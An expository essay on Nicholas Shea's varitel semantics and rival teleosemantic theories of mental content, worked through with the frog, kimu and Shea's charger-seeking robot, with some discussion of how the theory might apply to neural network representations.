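# Shea's varitel semantics and the content of neural network representations

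## Content and the theories that base it on history alone

Varitel semantics is a theory of mental representation that the philosopher Nicholas Shea set out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). It gives conditions under which an internal state of an animal or a machine is about something in the world, and a way to work out what the state is about. Shea had in mind the states that psychologists and neuroscientists cite to explain behaviour, such as the brain activity that guides an arm towards a cup.

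Varitel semantics grew out of teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Most teleosemanticists define those functions by history. For example, the function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why hearts exist. Shea keeps a role for history but doesn't base content on it alone. In his theory, content depends on which outcomes a system produces robustly and has come to produce through some shaping process, and on which relations between inner states and the world the system uses to produce them. The shaping process can be evolution, learning or an organism's own survival. Because learning counts, the theory has interested people who ask what artificial neural networks represent, since a network has a training history even though it has no ancestors.

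### What a theory of content has to explain

The content of a representation is what it is about, or the condition under which it is correct. One of Shea's examples is a cook's thought that each person needs 150 grams of pasta. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. In the Moniac, a computer that models the British economy with water in tanks, a water level is the vehicle and a quantity such as national income is the content. The physics of water and pipes determines how the water flows, and it would flow the same way if nobody had ever thought of it as money.

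The Moniac's contents are easy to explain because its builders and users supply them. Words plausibly get their meanings in a similar way, from the thoughts of the people who use them. But thoughts cannot all get their content from other thoughts. Some physical states must have content without an interpreter, and a theory is needed to explain how.

Correlation is a natural place to start, but it does not settle why a state is about one thing and not another. Smoke makes fire more probable, and a certain pattern of firing in the brain makes it more probable that there is a vertical edge in front of the animal. But any one state correlates with a great many things. A brain state usually correlates best with other brain states close by, and a state that correlates with eagles correlates at least as reliably with eagles-or-crows. Similarly, a thought might be about a dog or about the pattern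 of light that the dog casts on the retina, and if it is about the dog, it might represent it as a dog or merely as something brown and furry.

A simple causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, also cannot account for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, whose belief that there is a cat is usually caused by cats but on one occasion is caused by a small fox. On the simple causal theory, the fox is one of the causes, so the content becomes *a cat or a small fox* and Joan is right. The same reasoning would make every mistaken belief true. A standard test of a theory of content is therefore whether it allows for misrepresentation, in which a state has a content that does not fit the facts.

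A theory should also show why content is worth citing. People mostly cite it to explain success and failure. If a man misreads the time by fifteen minutes and reaches the platform about fifteen minutes after his train has left, the mistake explains both why he fails and how he fails. But there is always a full causal explanation that doesn't mention content, which here runs from the light leaving the clock, through his neurons, to his legs. Shea calls this a factorized explanation, and he asks a theory of content to show why citing content gives a better one.

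Calling part of a system a representation does not always help explain what the system does. In a rifle, the trigger moves the firing pin, the pin ignites the primer, and the primer sets off the propellant, which drives out the bullet. One could say that the pin's movement represents that someone has pulled the trigger, but this would add nothing to the list of causes. Shea thinks the same is true of the bacteria that carry tiny magnets and swim along the earth's magnetic field, a favourite example among philosophers.

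Shea gives intuition very little weight, unlike earlier philosophers, who tested theories of content against their sense of what a given state means and reached an impasse. For the states that interest him, it is hard to see why anyone's intuitions would be reliable. He restricts the theory to what he calls subpersonal states, whose content does not depend on consciousness, on justifying a person's beliefs, on giving reasons to other people, or on a sentence-like structure. This excludes ordinary beliefs and desires. The same distinction appears in discussions of machines. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. Shea's theory applies only to the internal representations.

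### Functions that come from the past

Teleosemantics adds to correlation a standard that a thing can fail to meet. In Larry Wright's classic 1973 formula, the function of a thing X is F when X is there because it does F, and F is a result of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is their function.

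The phrase "because it does F" needs some care, since a newborn's heart has done nothing to bring about its own existence. It exists because the hearts of the child's ancestors pumped blood. Karen Neander's 1991 definition of function for physiology makes this explicit. A part's function is to do what earlier parts of the same type did that added to the ancestors' fitness and so led natural selection to favour the genes for parts of that type.

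A thing can have a function of this kind without performing it. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, and sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs although nearly all of them die without doing so. Robert Cummins proposed a rival account in 1975, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some activity of the whole system. His critics reply that a broken part contributes nothing and so, on his account, has no function that it could fail to perform. Teleosemanticists want to model misrepresentation on malfunction, and most of them have sided with Wright.

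An account is purely historical (or etiological) when functions, and so contents, depend only on the past effects that explain why a trait is present. Several philosophers count only recent selection, because an emu's wings are no longer for flying even though selection once favoured forelimbs for flight. Most of these accounts let some kinds of learning create functions, as well as natural selection.

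### Four theories

Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, places every representation between a producer and a consumer, the system that responds to it. To find the content, one looks at past occasions when the consumer's response succeeded in the way that explains why such consumers exist, and asks what had to be true of the world for it to succeed. Her main example is the honeybee. A returning bee dances, and the bees that watch fly off in a matching direction for a matching distance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might go with nectar 400 metres away towards the sun. The content is that there is nectar at that spot, because nectar there made flights after such a dance succeed. Gravity also had to hold, but it held whatever the dance, and Millikan's explanation leaves it out. She also requires a rule that covers the whole set of dances, so that a change in the length of the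 waggle goes with a change in the distance it represents.

Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) reduces the idea to a schema. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is some end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear one of their alarm calls. Looking up is the appropriate response to eagles, so the call means *eagle*, even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls.

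For creatures with beliefs and desires, Papineau starts from desire. A desire's content is the effect for which past selection, or past reward, favoured it. A belief's content is roughly the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desire. When a hungry person walks to the fridge, for example, the belief behind the walk is that there is food in the fridge. The guarantee is imperfect because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody acts on a single belief, and even a full set of true beliefs does not ensure background conditions such as gravity and oxygen.

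Fred Dretske's account of content starts from the input. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition when, given suitable background circumstances, the state's occurrence makes the condition certain. Indication cannot be false, so it is not yet representation, but a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do so. In his 1988 book, states acquire such functions through conditioning. For example, an animal sees a light, reaches to the right and gets a peanut, and the reward cements the habit. As the philosopher Stephen Stich describes it, the inner state comes to cause the movement because of what it indicates, and indicating that thing becomes its function. The state's content therefore comes from the animal's own learning, and its ancestors need not have had a similar state.

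Neander also appeals to causes. On her theory, a sensory system has the function of responding to particular things by going into particular states, and each state represents the thing the system has the function of responding to in that way. If selection favoured a visual system for going into a certain state in the presence of red, the state represents red. The light that reaches the eye is a closer cause of the state, but Neander rules it out as the content because responding to the light was a means of responding to the red surface, and not the other way round. As *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, a commentary on her 2017 book, notes, she offers this theory only for low-level, non-conceptual cognition.

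### The frog

A healthy frog snaps its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past in the right way. Often enough the thing is an insect and the frog gets a meal. In 1990 Jerry Fodor used this example to argue that biological functions don't settle what a representation represents. One can describe the frog's detector as a device for finding flies or as a device for finding small, dark, moving things, and nothing in the biology seems to favour either description.

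Some teleosemanticists accept that the frog's state has no single determinate content, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett sees no problem with that. Others insist that the content is determinate but disagree about what it is. On Millikan's theory, the state means *frog food*. The prey-catching system exists because it fed frogs, and it could do so only when there was something nutritious where the tongue went. Papineau says the state means *flying insect*. Catching an insect leads to swallowing it, digesting it and leaving more offspring, but he stops at the catch because that is the effect peculiar to the prey-catching system. If the stomach fails to digest the insect, the prey-catching system has not malfunctioned. Papineau had earlier thought the state's content indeterminate, but he changed his mind because of the notion of a specific function, which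 he took from a 1995 paper by Neander. In that paper, Neander concluded that the state represents a small, dark thing. She argues that no frog's visual system reacts to nutritional value as such, and that selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity no frog ever had.

These theories disagree about a frog that snaps at a passing speck of dirt. Millikan and Papineau hold that the frog has misrepresented the speck, while Neander holds that it has represented the speck correctly but failed to get food. Neander's theory still allows for misrepresentation in other cases, such as frogs with damage to the thalamus, which will lunge at an experimenter's hand or at their own limbs. Nicholas Agar includes all the properties in the content, giving *small, dark, moving frog food*, while Manolo Martínez argues that the content is the natural kind that explains why the properties occur together, roughly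 *fly*.

All parties to this dispute can agree on what ancestral frogs did and why it benefited them, but they differ over which part of that history fixes the content. The history does not settle the question, but the role that content is supposed to play might. Attributing the content *frog food* helps to explain why snapping has kept frogs alive. Attributing *small, dark and moving* predicts what a frog will snap at, and it sits better with mainstream theories of vision, on which perception represents the surface features of things before any deeper ones.

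Paul Pietroski's example of the imaginary kimu separates these two jobs more sharply. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. These kimu like being in that state, so they climb the nearest hill every dawn to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley below. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like *snorf-free this way*. But the kimu would walk straight to a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf, as one would expect if the state represented red. Papineau replies that those who have the intuition that it represents red are reading a general-purpose visual system into a story that contains none. On his view, a visual state that served many different ends might well represent red, but one that only got the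 creature away from predators would not. That seems a fair reply as far as it goes, though accepting it means giving up a content that predicts the behaviour for one that explains its survival value.

### Where purely historical accounts run into trouble

The best-known difficulty for these theories is creatures without a history. If functions require a past, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that formed by chance a moment ago has no functions, and therefore no contents, however well it talks. Ordinary scientific practice also poses a problem. *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, an extended abstract on functions without history, points out that psychologists and neuroscientists posit representations freely without referring to evolutionary history. They appear to be describing how the system works now.

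The problem of indeterminate content extends beyond the frog, because selection favours whole chains of effects. In Neander's example, a change in the shape of antelopes' haemoglobin raised their oxygen uptake, which let them reach higher ground, where richer summer pasture improved their health and their chances of breeding. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for all of these effects, so Wright's formula does not single one out. Current theories can reply, but *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, which proposes its own solution, reports a consensus that none of the earlier ones is convincing.

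The human brain learns to represent most of what it represents, and learning is hard to accommodate in a theory built for natural selection. Millikan answers that learned states can derive their functions from the mechanism that produces them. A baby's mechanism for tracking faces evolved to re-identify individuals, so when it learns what the baby's father looks like, the new state has the function of tracking him. This works when the learning mechanism has a specific function, but Shea objects that much learning is general-purpose. Someone who learns the song of a loon, a water bird, may have a state that tracks loons, one particular loon, or just a pattern of sound, and an evolved function as broad as "find regularities in the input" does not determine which. Millikan and Dretske both let some learning create functions directly, but Dretske's account of how content explains behaviour covers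 only learning from reward.

Consumers are also hard to identify in the mammalian brain. With bees, producer and consumer are different animals, and in the frog one can point to the eye as producer and the machinery of the tongue as consumer. In diagrams of the mammalian brain, however, connections run forwards, backwards and sideways and skip levels. Behaviour depends on many representations at once, and no separate subsystem takes them all in and acts. Papineau allows a consumer whose output is a further representation. On his view, an edge detector represents edges because the next stage, when it builds up whole objects, treats the detector's signals in a way that suits edges. Shea doubts that one can say what success is for such a consumer without presupposing the contents that the theory is meant to explain. He does not think the objection is fatal, but he considers it an advantage to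 do without consumers.

Finally, a state's historical function may not help explain behaviour. Wright's formula explains why a trait exists, but it is unclear why the reason a state exists should help explain what its owner does now. Papineau reports a version of this challenge from philosophers who accept much of his picture but want the biology removed. Dretske's answer was that content explains why a system is wired as it is, while physiology explains the moment-by-moment causes. Shea regards Dretske as an exception, because most theorists of content have said little about why content, as their theories determine it, should explain anything.

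### Neural networks in outline

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The output is the unit's activation, a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable constant and f is the fixed rule. In ordinary use, a trained network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, while its activations change. When Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a language model represents the world, they treat patterns of activation as the candidate vehicles of content.

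Training sets the network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is on a given example. For each weight, gradient descent calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The new weight is w − η × ∂L/∂w, where w is the old weight, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over a vast number of examples.

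A large language model is a network whose input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and as the lists pass through the layers, a mechanism called attention lets each one take in information from the tokens before it. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text runs "The cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is about 1.39, and at 0.5 it would be about 0.69. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained model, for example to make it more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly or that pass automatic checks.

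This process directly rewards plausible continuations at first, and then answers that raters like. As Goldstein and Levinstein observe, nothing in it rewards truth as such.

*Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* compares training directly to evolution, with the loss corresponding to fitness and gradient descent to differential reproduction. The parallel is limited because evolution works on a population of variants, some of which leave more offspring, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts a single network and calculates the direction of the adjustment. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, conclude that a theory that grounds content solely in evolutionary history will struggle with language models. That is surely right, but it does not rule out historical accounts in general. A trained weight has its value because of what training did to the loss, and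 whether that is enough like being "there because it does F" depends on which kinds of learning can create a function.

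## How a simple robot comes to represent its distance from a charger

Shea works out the details of his theory on an imaginary robot that runs back and forth along a workbench. Only four of its internal states matter, so one can check by hand what each does, which is hardly possible for a brain. The design comes from a common account of how people reach for things, in which the brain compares where the hand is with where it should be and keeps correcting the movement until the two agree.

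### Four registers and a charger

The robot has a register, r, whose level rises and falls with the robot's position on the bench. Another register, t, holds a target level. The robot computes the difference, δ = t − r, and a drive register, a, turns δ into a velocity for the wheels. The robot moves faster when the difference is bigger and stops when δ reaches zero, at the target, where there is a charger.

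Shea gives no figures, but suppose the charger is at 10, the robot starts at 3, and each step covers half the difference, δ, that the robot registers. At the start δ is 7, so the robot moves 3.5 and arrives at 6.5. Now δ is 3.5, and the next two steps take the robot to 8.25 and then 9.125. Because δ halves with each step, it is 7/2ⁿ after n steps, and after ten steps the robot is within a hundredth of a unit of the charger. If somebody pushes the robot back from 8.25 to 5, δ becomes 5, and the next two steps take the robot to 7.5 and then 8.75.

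Now suppose the position sensor develops a fault, so that r reads 2 too high wherever the robot is.

| Steps taken | Position (r accurate) | δ (r accurate) | Position (r 2 too high) | r (2 too high) | δ (r 2 too high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8.25 | 1.75 | 6.75 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9.125 | 0.875 | 7.375 | 9.375 | 0.625 |
| Many | 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

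The faulty robot stops at 8, because r reads 10 there and δ is zero. When it starts from the other end of the bench, at 15, it rolls past the charger and again stops at 8.

Suppose r represents the robot's position, t the charger's position, and δ the distance between them. When all three are correct, the robot reaches the charger. With the faulty sensor, r represents the robot as being at 10 when it is at 8, and this mistake explains why the robot misses the charger, by how much, and on which side.

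The mistake also spreads predictably. The robot calculates δ from r, so at 8 it represents the remaining distance as zero when it is really 2. But t doesn't depend on r, so it is still correct. If noise had instead reduced t to 8, the robot would have stopped in the same place with r correct and t wrong. Shea thinks such patterns are hard to explain if contents are only a convenient summary of behaviour, but easy to explain if they belong to real parts of the system.

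The robot can also be wrong without having a broken part. If someone moves the charger to 12 overnight, t becomes wrong even though every component works as well as before. Shea allows for this kind of error, so he doesn't equate misrepresentation with malfunction.

All of this takes for granted what the robot's states represent. Shea still has to explain why stopping at 8 is a failure rather than just another thing the robot does, and why r represents position when its level also correlates with many other things. He answers with an account of the robot's task and the correlations it uses to perform that task.

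### What makes reaching the charger a task

A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that has a suitable history or a designer behind it. Shea defines the two parts separately.

An output F is a robust outcome function of a system S if and only if S produces F in response to a range of different inputs and under various external conditions that could affect its success. The output can be a bodily movement, an action or a result of an action. S can be an individual or a lineage, such as a species.

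Not every difference in inputs or external conditions counts. If a detector goes into the same state at 19.5, 20 and 20.5 degrees, Shea treats those temperatures as one kind of input. If an increase in light also puts it into that state, there are two kinds. The alignment of the planets is an external condition, but not usually a relevant one. Shea also excludes a ball that shakes all the time and so always ends up at the bottom of a shallow crater, because nothing about its surroundings affects what it does. The system doesn't need a variety of methods, though. A plant that scatters its seeds in every direction can qualify, as long as several cues about the season affect when it does so.

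The robot qualifies because it reaches the charger from many starting points and after many kinds of interference, though Shea admits that its robustness is modest. It is arguably a borderline case, since it registers its position through only one sensor, and Shea denies that a plant has a task function if it opens and closes its flowers in response to temperature alone. Presumably the robot qualifies and the plant doesn't because each of the robot's positions produces a different level of r and a different movement, but there is no sharp boundary between such cases.

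Robustness alone does not make one stopping place right and another wrong. If a random event changes t to 6, the robot will go to 6 from anywhere on the bench, as reliably as it used to go to 10. Nothing in its present dispositions makes this a failure. Shea makes the point with a robot that assembled itself by chance, and concludes that success and failure require some history.

The relevant history is what he calls stabilization. F is a stabilized function of S if and only if producing F has systematically helped to keep F going in one of these ways:

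- by contributing directly to the evolutionary success of systems of S's kind that produce F;
- by contributing, through learning, to S's disposition to produce F;
- where S is an organism, by contributing directly to S's own persistence.

Any one of the three processes is enough to produce a task function. Shea's example of all three together is a mountain chickadee, a small bird that hides food and comes back for it. Recovering food helped her ancestors to leave offspring, has rewarded her own searching, and has kept her alive. But the processes can also occur separately. A rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its own brain acquires a task function through learning, although the habit does nothing for its survival and harms its chances of leaving offspring. Some male spiders approach females that will eat them, a behaviour favoured by natural selection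 even though it kills the spider. And when a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, making the parent smile becomes a function of the clapping, whatever the child's evolutionary history.

The words "directly" and "systematically" further narrow what counts as a function. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving the arm and getting the grape both help to explain why the habit lasts, but only getting the grape contributes directly to its lasting. An accident that rewards a movement once creates no function if there is no systematic reason for the reward.

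Shea prefers a list to a single formula because Wright's formula, which defines a thing's function as the effect that explains why it is there, is too broad. A small rock on a river bed may stay where it is because it holds up a larger rock, which pins it down. A leaking gas hose may keep leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to fix it. Both cases fit the formula, but neither gives us a reason to talk about representation.

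Shea also considers defining functions by how an outcome would benefit a system in future, and gives two reasons against it. First, almost any behaviour would help an animal survive in some circumstances, so there would be far too many functions. Second, a future benefit cannot explain why the behaviour happens now, while a past one can.

A designer's intention can take the place of stabilization. An engineer could build a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. Reaching the source would be a task function of that robot, even though feedback would never stabilize that outcome. In full, F is a task function of S if and only if F is a robust outcome function of S and is either a stabilized function of S or something that a designer intended S to produce. Shea includes design because designed machines behave so much like the other cases, but then sets it aside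 because an engineer's intentions already have content and so cannot help to explain how content arises in the first place.

### Two ways to give the robot a history

Shea describes two versions of the robot that are supposed to have a task function without appeal to a designer. In one, the robot will stop moving unless it recharges from time to time. If we later find it still running and heading for the charger, part of the reason is that it has reached the charger before. Shea counts reaching the charger as contributing to the robot's persistence.

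By Shea's own definition, however, persistence creates functions only for organisms. He restricts it deliberately, because otherwise the rock and the gas hose would count as having functions. Organisms constantly rebuild themselves, and Shea contrasts them with a car that monitors its own condition and fixes some of its faults. The robot is surely closer to the car. Strictly speaking, then, recharging does not give this version of the robot a stabilized function, although Shea writes as if it did.

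The other version avoids the problem. In it, t changes at random from time to time, sending the robot to different places until it happens to recharge. The recharge fixes t at its current level, and from then on the robot goes to the charger. It does so because going there once led to a recharge, so reaching the charger is a function that comes from learning. One success is enough, since Shea allows for learning from a single episode. He also uses this version when he turns from functions to content.

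Persistence is a contested part of the theory even for organisms. Dupre (2020), in *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, illustrates persistence with earthworms, which make the soil better for earthworms by churning it up. Shea points out that persistence is less selective than the other processes. A bacterium that swims away from a poison stays alive with all of its dispositions, whereas natural selection and learning favour particular ones. Robert Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, leaves persistence out of his discussion of Shea because he thinks it raises too many unaddressed questions. *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions* (2026), a student thesis, argues that persistence cannot stabilize functions for representation at all.

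The outcome of that dispute doesn't affect the second robot or an artificial network, neither of which is an organism. Both cases depend on what counts as learning. Shea gives no general definition of learning and relies on the behavioural sciences' category of learning from feedback. One could reasonably ask whether that category includes a register that changes at random until something good happens.

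### From correlation to content

The registers also have to stand in useful relations to the world. The relation that matters for the robot is correlation, and Shea defines it with probabilities. A thing a in state F carries correlational information about a thing b being in state G if and only if

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb).

In words, the probability that b is in G, given that a is in F, differs from the overall probability that b is in G. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be at any of ten places on the bench, so the probability that it is at place 3 is 0.1. If that probability rises to 0.95 when r reads 3, then r's reading 3 carries correlational information about the robot's being at place 3.

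Some correlations are no use in new cases. Shea imagines a shade of green that, on meat, is a sign of a harmful bacterium. Someone who falls ill after eating green meat might avoid everything of that colour, including certain leaves. If the leaves are also poisonous, because of a toxin that keeps plant-eaters away, the person will be right about them only by accident, since the colour correlates with danger for different reasons in meat and plants.

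To rule this out, Shea defines exploitable correlational information. It requires that, throughout certain regions, a's being in state F raises the probability that b is in state G, or lowers it throughout, for a single reason. Regions can be places and times or just collections of things, and they can be small, such as one girl's facial expressions while she is a teenager. The correlation can also be weak, since even an unreliable sign of a predator is worth acting on when ignoring it could be fatal.

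The definition extends to whole ranges of states. A person who has learned from a few trees that the number of rings matches the age can work out that a tree with forty-two rings is forty-two years old, even if she has never seen one that old. This works because the same reason connects rings with age in every case. Similarly, r can carry information about a position the robot has never occupied.

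Exploitable correlations are still too common to determine content. The level of r correlates with the robot's position, but also with the activity of the sensor that feeds it and, if a lamp stands at one end of the bench, with the brightness of the light where the robot is. Shea selects among these correlations by asking which ones explain how the robot performs its task. The explanation has to cover both how reaching the charger became stabilized and how the robot reaches it from different positions and despite interference.

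Unmediated explanatory information (UE information) is the exploitable correlational information carried by a system's components that plays an unmediated role in this explanation. A correlation plays a mediated role if the explanation works only with the help of a further correlation, between the condition the component correlates with and some other condition. The explanation must also appeal to how the components work together as an algorithm. The robot's algorithm subtracts r from t and turns the result into movement.

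Suppose the lamp's brightness at position x is 100 − 5x, so that it is 85 where the robot starts and 50 at the charger. Then r correlates with both the robot's position and the brightness there, but it carries UE information about position and not about brightness, because the correlation with position helps explain why the robot reaches the charger without any added fact about brightness. In terms of brightness, r correlates with the brightness at the robot, t with the brightness at the charger, and δ with the difference, which is 35. Since the wheels cover distance, we would have to add that brightness falls by 5 for each unit of distance to explain the robot's success from these correlations.

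The sensor's activity is ruled out for the same reason, since it matters to the explanation only because it correlates with position. The drive register a correlates with how fast the wheels turn, but this matters only because turning wheels move the robot. The remaining correlations are between r and the robot's position, t and the charger's location, δ and the distance between them, and a and the robot's velocity.

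According to Shea, if a component of a system with task functions carries UE information about a condition, the component represents that condition. No part of the robot has to read or interpret the registers, and Shea doesn't have to single out a consumer. But some of the information must come in from the world, because a system that only produced effects couldn't fit its behaviour to its circumstances.

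Shea asks which correlations figure in a causal explanation of the robot's success. This differs from saying that the robot has whatever contents best explain its behaviour, which might make content depend on which explanations an observer finds useful. Shea assumes that facts about causal explanation are objective, and adds that if they are not, the other sciences have the same problem. In their 2020 review, Daniel Calder and Jonny Lee argue that Shea needs more argument to get from the usefulness of content in explanations to its reality.

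### The frog's fly

The frog is a harder case because philosophers disagree about it, but Shea treats it the same way. In his simplified version, certain cells in the frog's eye each make the tongue dart to a particular spot. A cell's firing correlates with small, dark things at its spot, and less closely with flies or nutritious flying objects there.

Catching something at that spot fed the frog's ancestors. The cell's correlation with small, dark things explains this only if we add that such things were often nutritious, so its role in the explanation is mediated. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it directly. Shea therefore concludes that the cell represents a nutritious flying object at that spot. The cell responds more reliably to small, dark things, but UE information doesn't have to involve the strongest correlation.

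Shea rules out several other candidates for what the frog represents. The pattern of light on the retina helps explain the frog's success only indirectly, like the sensor in the robot. *Something that promotes fitness* fails because it restates the fact that catching the object helped the frog without explaining it. *Something worth eating* is too general, because the frog catches other kinds of prey in other ways and the content should reflect that difference. *A fly somewhere nearby* leaves out the fly's location, which explains why the tongue goes where it does.

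On Shea's account, a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt misrepresents it. He agrees with Millikan and Papineau here and disagrees with Neander, who holds that the frog represents a *small, dark thing*. Neander points out that scientists who study how toads catch prey want to know which features a toad can pick out. Shea replies that how an animal detects a thing is a different question from what it represents. He adds that Neander's contents explain failure poorly. A toad that moves to a place full of small, dark, moving things that aren't food will do badly, but on her account it will have represented everything correctly.

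That is a good argument if content is meant to explain success and failure, but not if it is meant to predict what a frog will snap at. Shea adds an explicit reason for choosing one link in the chain from light to nourishment, and the same reason settles the case of a robot with no ancestors. He also applies it to Pietroski's kimu, creatures whose liking for red keeps them away from predators. If they are as simple as the frog, he says, their inner state represents the direction free of predators.

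### What a better sensor would do

Since people can disagree about what counts as an unmediated explanation, Shea offers a test that is easier to apply. For each condition a component might represent, we imagine strengthening or weakening the component's correlation with it while everything else stays the same. The best candidate for UE information is the correlation whose strengthening would most raise the chance of performing the task and whose weakening would most lower it.

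Suppose that noise in the robot makes r unreliable, so that when r is at a given level, the robot is in the matching position only 95 per cent of the time. Suppose too that the robot reaches the charger exactly when r is right. If the correlation between r and position rises from 95 to 100 per cent, so does the robot's rate of success. The lamp flickers a little, so brightness matches position only 98 per cent of the time. A perfect correlation between r and brightness would therefore raise success to 98 per cent at most, so the test favours position.

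If the frog's cell correlated perfectly with nutritious flying objects, the frog would dart its tongue only at food, but if the cell correlated perfectly with small, dark things, the frog would still dart its tongue at specks of dirt.

Shea presents the test as evidence about UE information, not as a definition of it. The test can give the wrong result when a system has a backup for some component, since weakening that component's correlations may then make no difference to success. He also restricts the test to natural properties. Otherwise it would select something like *the robot is at this position and there is no noise anywhere in the system* for r, since a perfect correlation with that condition would guarantee success. Such artificial conditions are poor candidates for a causal explanation.

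### A charger or a place worth reaching

The contents of the robot's states are still not fully precise. The target register correlates equally well with the location of the charger, the location of a place worth reaching, and the location of a place where something happens that reinforces the robot's behaviour. In a more varied world, one of these conditions could hold without the others. But on this workbench the charger is the only place worth reaching, and all three conditions explain the robot's success equally directly.

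Shea accepts that there is no fact about which of the conditions t represents. One could say that t is correct if any of them holds, or that t has a single content that English words are too precise to capture, and he doesn't choose between these options. The frog's cell is similar. Nothing determines whether it represents *fly* or *flying nutritious object*, and he suggests the word "flyish" for its content.

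Shea thinks some indeterminacy is to be expected in a simple system, though critics of teleosemantics usually treat it as an objection. Nothing inside the frog could make the difference between representing a kind of insect and representing a kind of food, so a theory that implied a difference would be suspicious. Adding components tends to reduce the indeterminacy, because their contents have to fit together. For example, if t represents the location of the charger, δ has to represent the distance to the charger rather than the distance to a place worth reaching.

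This answer is easier to accept for robots and frogs than for people, who can think about flies without thinking about food. Shea's theory doesn't cover such thoughts, which he attributes to the much greater complexity of human concepts.

### Why the outcome has to be robust

Most teleosemantic theories require a history but not robustness. Shea's theory requires both, as well as correlations or other exploitable relations. In *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, Sánchez calls it a hybrid because it supplements teleosemantics with non-historical features.

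Robustness is meant to explain what content adds to a complete list of causes. When the robot starts at 3, the list runs from the sensor through the registers to wheel movements of 3.5, 1.75 and 0.875. When it starts at 15 with an accurate sensor, the movements are −2.5, −1.25 and −0.625. A push along the way produces another series. Each list is complete, but it is hard to see what the lists have in common by looking only at sensors and wheels. In each case the robot ends up at the charger because r correlates with the robot's position and t with the charger's.

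Shea compares this to watching a teenager's thumbs on a phone without seeing the screen. The movements look arbitrary until one knows what is happening in the game. He calls the general pattern "bridging". Many different inputs at the surface of a system, and often many different movements, connect the same distant condition with the same distant result. An explanation in terms of content captures this pattern, which a list of causes breaks up into separate cases.

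A rifle has no bridging because only one route leads from the trigger to the bullet. Shea applies the same reasoning to magnetic bacteria. Swimming towards oxygen-free water is one of their stabilized functions, but it isn't a robust outcome function because the standard description includes only one route from the magnetic field to the movement.

Bridging comes in degrees, and so does the usefulness of content. Shea considers a thermostat that senses both sunlight and temperature and controls a radiator and an air vent. The thermostat arguably has, by design, the task function of keeping the room at a steady temperature, and its states have content. But citing that content explains hardly anything beyond what a list of causes would explain. For Shea, then, a state can have content even when citing it would be pointless.

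Shea also explains why robustness and stabilization so often occur together. Natural selection favours animals that can get food in many circumstances, and learning lets an animal find new routes to the same result. When a system has both features, its history explains why it produces the outcome, and its internal states, together with their relations to the world, explain how. On this view, recognizing a representation is informative because a cluster of other facts comes with it.

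Rupert objects to the role of success and failure in this account. He argues that cognitive science explains why people do one thing rather than another, and that whether the behaviour succeeds is usually irrelevant. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it may be more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name items of furniture. Psychologists explain such effects in terms of representations, but writing "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. He makes much the same point about delusions and about throwing a broken can-opener across the room in frustration. In his published reply, Shea includes this among the objections that seem to him most critical.

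Rupert's objection applies only partly to the robot. We can explain why the robot stops at 8 by saying that r is 2 too high, without calling the outcome a failure. But "too high" makes sense only if r's level represents a position, and r correlates with many other things, so something has to determine that it represents position rather than one of those. In Shea's theory, the robot's task does this. Rupert finds it plausible that the causes of robust behaviour, and of its becoming stable, could determine content in roughly the way Shea describes. Rupert's examples therefore challenge the claim that the purpose of content is to explain success more than they challenge the method for working out what r represents. They also suggest that many human representations will have no obvious task to give them content.

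### Several sufficient conditions

Shea calls his theory pluralist because it allows content to arise in several ways. Task functions can come from evolution, learning, persistence or design. The exploitable relation can be a correlation, as in the robot, or a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations in the world. Any source can be paired with either relation, giving eight combinations. Shea claims that each combination is sufficient for content, but he doesn't claim that any one of them is necessary, or that content always requires one of the eight. He expects beliefs, desires and conscious states to need a different theory, perhaps more than one.

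Pluralism lets Shea answer a familiar kind of counterexample. If someone describes a state that obviously has content but has no task function, he can say that it has its content in some other way. But the theory alone cannot show that a state lacks content, because its conditions for having content are sufficient but not necessary.

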